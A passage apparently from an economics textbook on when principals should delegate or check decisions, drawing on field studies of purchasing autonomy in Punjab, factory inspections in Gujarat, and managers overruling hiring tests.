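In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) studied a game in which one person could keep the authority to decide or delegate it. People often kept it even when they would have earned more by delegating. Those in control then put in more effort than was in their interest, while many subordinates put in too little to serve their own. In a lecture on the study, Fehr (2010) added that people who disliked losses more were more likely to keep authority, and that a substantial minority of subordinates made no effort, despite being paid to.

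In the earlier example, an owner with the final word gained 43.3 when she and the manager agreed 60% of the time. If the manager gave up entirely, the owner would investigate more, but she would become informed only half the time and gain only 25. Aghion and Tirole's model may therefore understate how much an owner loses by keeping control. The experiments also suggest that an owner's wish to approve every order is weak evidence that approving them is worthwhile.

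### Purchasing officers in Punjab

Bandiera and colleagues worked with the government of Punjab, in Pakistan, to test the value of prior approval among 600 officials in 26 districts who bought supplies for public offices. They moved authority from the officials' monitors to some of the officials and also introduced performance pay.

Autonomy alone reduced the prices that officials paid by 9%, without reducing quality. That saving is net of any increase in padded bills, since the prices already include them. Prices wouldn't show whether an official bought things his office didn't need, which is one reason to keep some review after the purchase. Performance pay had little effect except where the monitor approved purchases promptly, presumably because a bonus for low prices is of little use to an official who can't get his purchases approved in time.

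The delays show that the monitor is an agent too. The government wants him to prevent waste, but he may want to avoid blame or increase his influence. He also loses little when he makes others wait, whereas the owner who checks her purchasing manager's decisions bears the losses from her own delays.

Punjab's result required only that officials do better alone than official and monitor combined, even if they did not share the government's aims perfectly. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a column on the study, concludes that requiring approval before purchases probably does more harm than good in many places, and suggests more autonomy with rigorous audits afterwards.

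### Factory inspections in Gujarat

If random checks can deter misconduct, a regulator that inspects more factories at random should get less pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, tested this with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. According to the research network J-PAL's page on the trial, of the same title, the researchers randomly assigned 481 of 960 highly polluting plants to extra inspections and left inspections of the other 479 unchanged. Each plant in the first group was to get at least one inspection in the first quarter of the year and another with probability 0.66 in each later quarter, or about three a year. The regulator could not choose which plants got the extra inspections.

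The number of inspections more than doubled, but compliance rose only slightly. Duflo and colleagues report in the working paper that the treated plants were more than twice as likely as the others to receive an inspection and a citation for exceeding the limits, so someone who judged the programme by these counts would have called it a success.

The regulator's own inspectors chose their targets more effectively. Half of the plants received fewer than one of these discretionary inspections a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. Duflo and colleagues used the experiment to estimate a model of how the regulator chooses plants. In simulations with this model, inspections the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

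The deterrence condition helps explain the result. The law allowed the regulator to close a plant or cut off its water and electricity, but in practice the costs of regulation fell mostly on extreme polluters. For an ordinary violator, F was small, so doubling q changed little. In the 2014 version, which draws on 10,000 interactions between plants and the regulator, Duflo and colleagues estimate that an average inspection cost a plant in the treated group about half as much as it cost a plant in the other group.

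Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator's information about plants was still poor and that better monitoring of pollution would reduce emissions, so the experiment does not show that the regulator needed to monitor less. But it used the little it knew to choose which plants to inspect better than a lottery would have. An owner who has some idea of which orders are suspicious should likewise check those more often, and perhaps add a few random checks so that any order might be checked.

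### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Discretion did worse in a study of recruitment. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) used data from 15 firms that hired people for the same kind of low-skilled service job. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. They encouraged recruitment managers to use the ratings but let them hire whomever they preferred.

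The test itself was useful, since people hired with it stayed about 25% longer than people hired without it. The researchers could make this comparison because workplaces began using the test at different times. Longer stays mattered to the firms because the typical worker who left had stayed only 99 days, and the first weeks of every job were paid training.

Hoffman and colleagues then asked whether managers overruled the test for good reasons. In their model, a manager values an applicant at

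(1 − k) · a + k · b

where a is the applicant's value to the firm, b is whatever else attracts the manager, and k is his bias. The b term can be favouritism or an honest misjudgement, such as too much confidence in his impressions from an interview. Both good information and bias lead him to overrule the test more often. Good information should make those exceptions successful, and bias should make them fail.

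To compare managers, the researchers counted exceptions, or cases where a manager hired one applicant and rejected another with a better colour. They then divided by the largest number possible for that group. Suppose a manager hires two of ten applicants, of whom five are green, three yellow and two red. If he hires one green and one yellow, he passes over four greens for the yellow, which makes four exceptions. Hiring both reds would have made 16, so his rate is 25%. The actual average was 22%, across about 91,000 people hired by 445 managers.

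Managers with higher exception rates hired people who left sooner, even compared with managers who faced similar applicants. They also did not seem to be accepting shorter service in exchange for faster work. In the firms with data on output per hour, which covered about a quarter of the workers, exceptions were not associated with higher output.

The firms did not assign exceptions at random. The researchers also saw who was hired but not who received an offer, so a manager would appear to have ignored the test if several green applicants turned him down. The researchers tried to allow for this by comparing managers at the same workplace and adjusting for the mix of applicants, but they could not rule it out completely.

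Even if bias explains the result, firms should not necessarily ban exceptions, because managers who make few of them may reserve them for applicants they have good reason to prefer. A limit on exceptions, or Frankel's requirement for the average test score, would let firms use some of what managers know about applicants while preventing the most frequent overruling.

### Which decisions to check

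The cases differ in what a mistake costs, how many similar decisions there are, what the agent knows and how far his aims differ from the principal's:

| Decision | Cost of one mistake | Similar decisions | Agent's advantage in information | Conflict of aims | Arrangement that the evidence or theory favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying office supplies in Punjab | Low | Many | Knows local suppliers and needs | Some, and the monitor has aims of his own | Autonomy, with audits afterwards |
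| Choosing plants to inspect in Gujarat | High if an extreme polluter escapes | Many | Has rough knowledge of who pollutes | Possible leniency | Discretion over targets, with better measurement |
| Hiring service staff | Moderate | Very many | Learns from interviews, but a test is also available | Favouritism and overconfidence | More weight on the test and fewer exceptions |
| Updating transplant priorities | Very high, and irreversible | Repeated for each patient | Chooses when to report voluntary results | Strong, since each centre wants organs for its patients | Required evidence, most often where priority is high |

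When there are many similar decisions, the principal can check a sample instead of every one, and can learn from their results. The firms in the hiring study had made thousands of exceptions, and without that many they could not have discovered that exceptions went badly. When there is only one decision, the principal can't sample or learn from the results of others like it, so she has more reason to check it before it takes effect if a mistake would be serious.

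An independent source of information can matter more than the size of the conflict, because an owner with nothing to compare the manager's choice to can object to it but not improve it. The firms in the hiring study could use the test to question a manager's choice without interviewing the applicants again. The monitors in Punjab could refuse or delay a purchase, but this didn't give them a better idea of what the supplies should cost.

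None of the three field studies covers rare decisions where one mistake could ruin the organisation, so the case for approving those in advance rests on the break-even calculation. That calculation depends on how much a mistake would cost, whereas most approval limits are based on the price of the order. If the failure of a cheap seal would stop the whole factory, the owner should give checking that order priority over checking an order for expensive desks that she could return.
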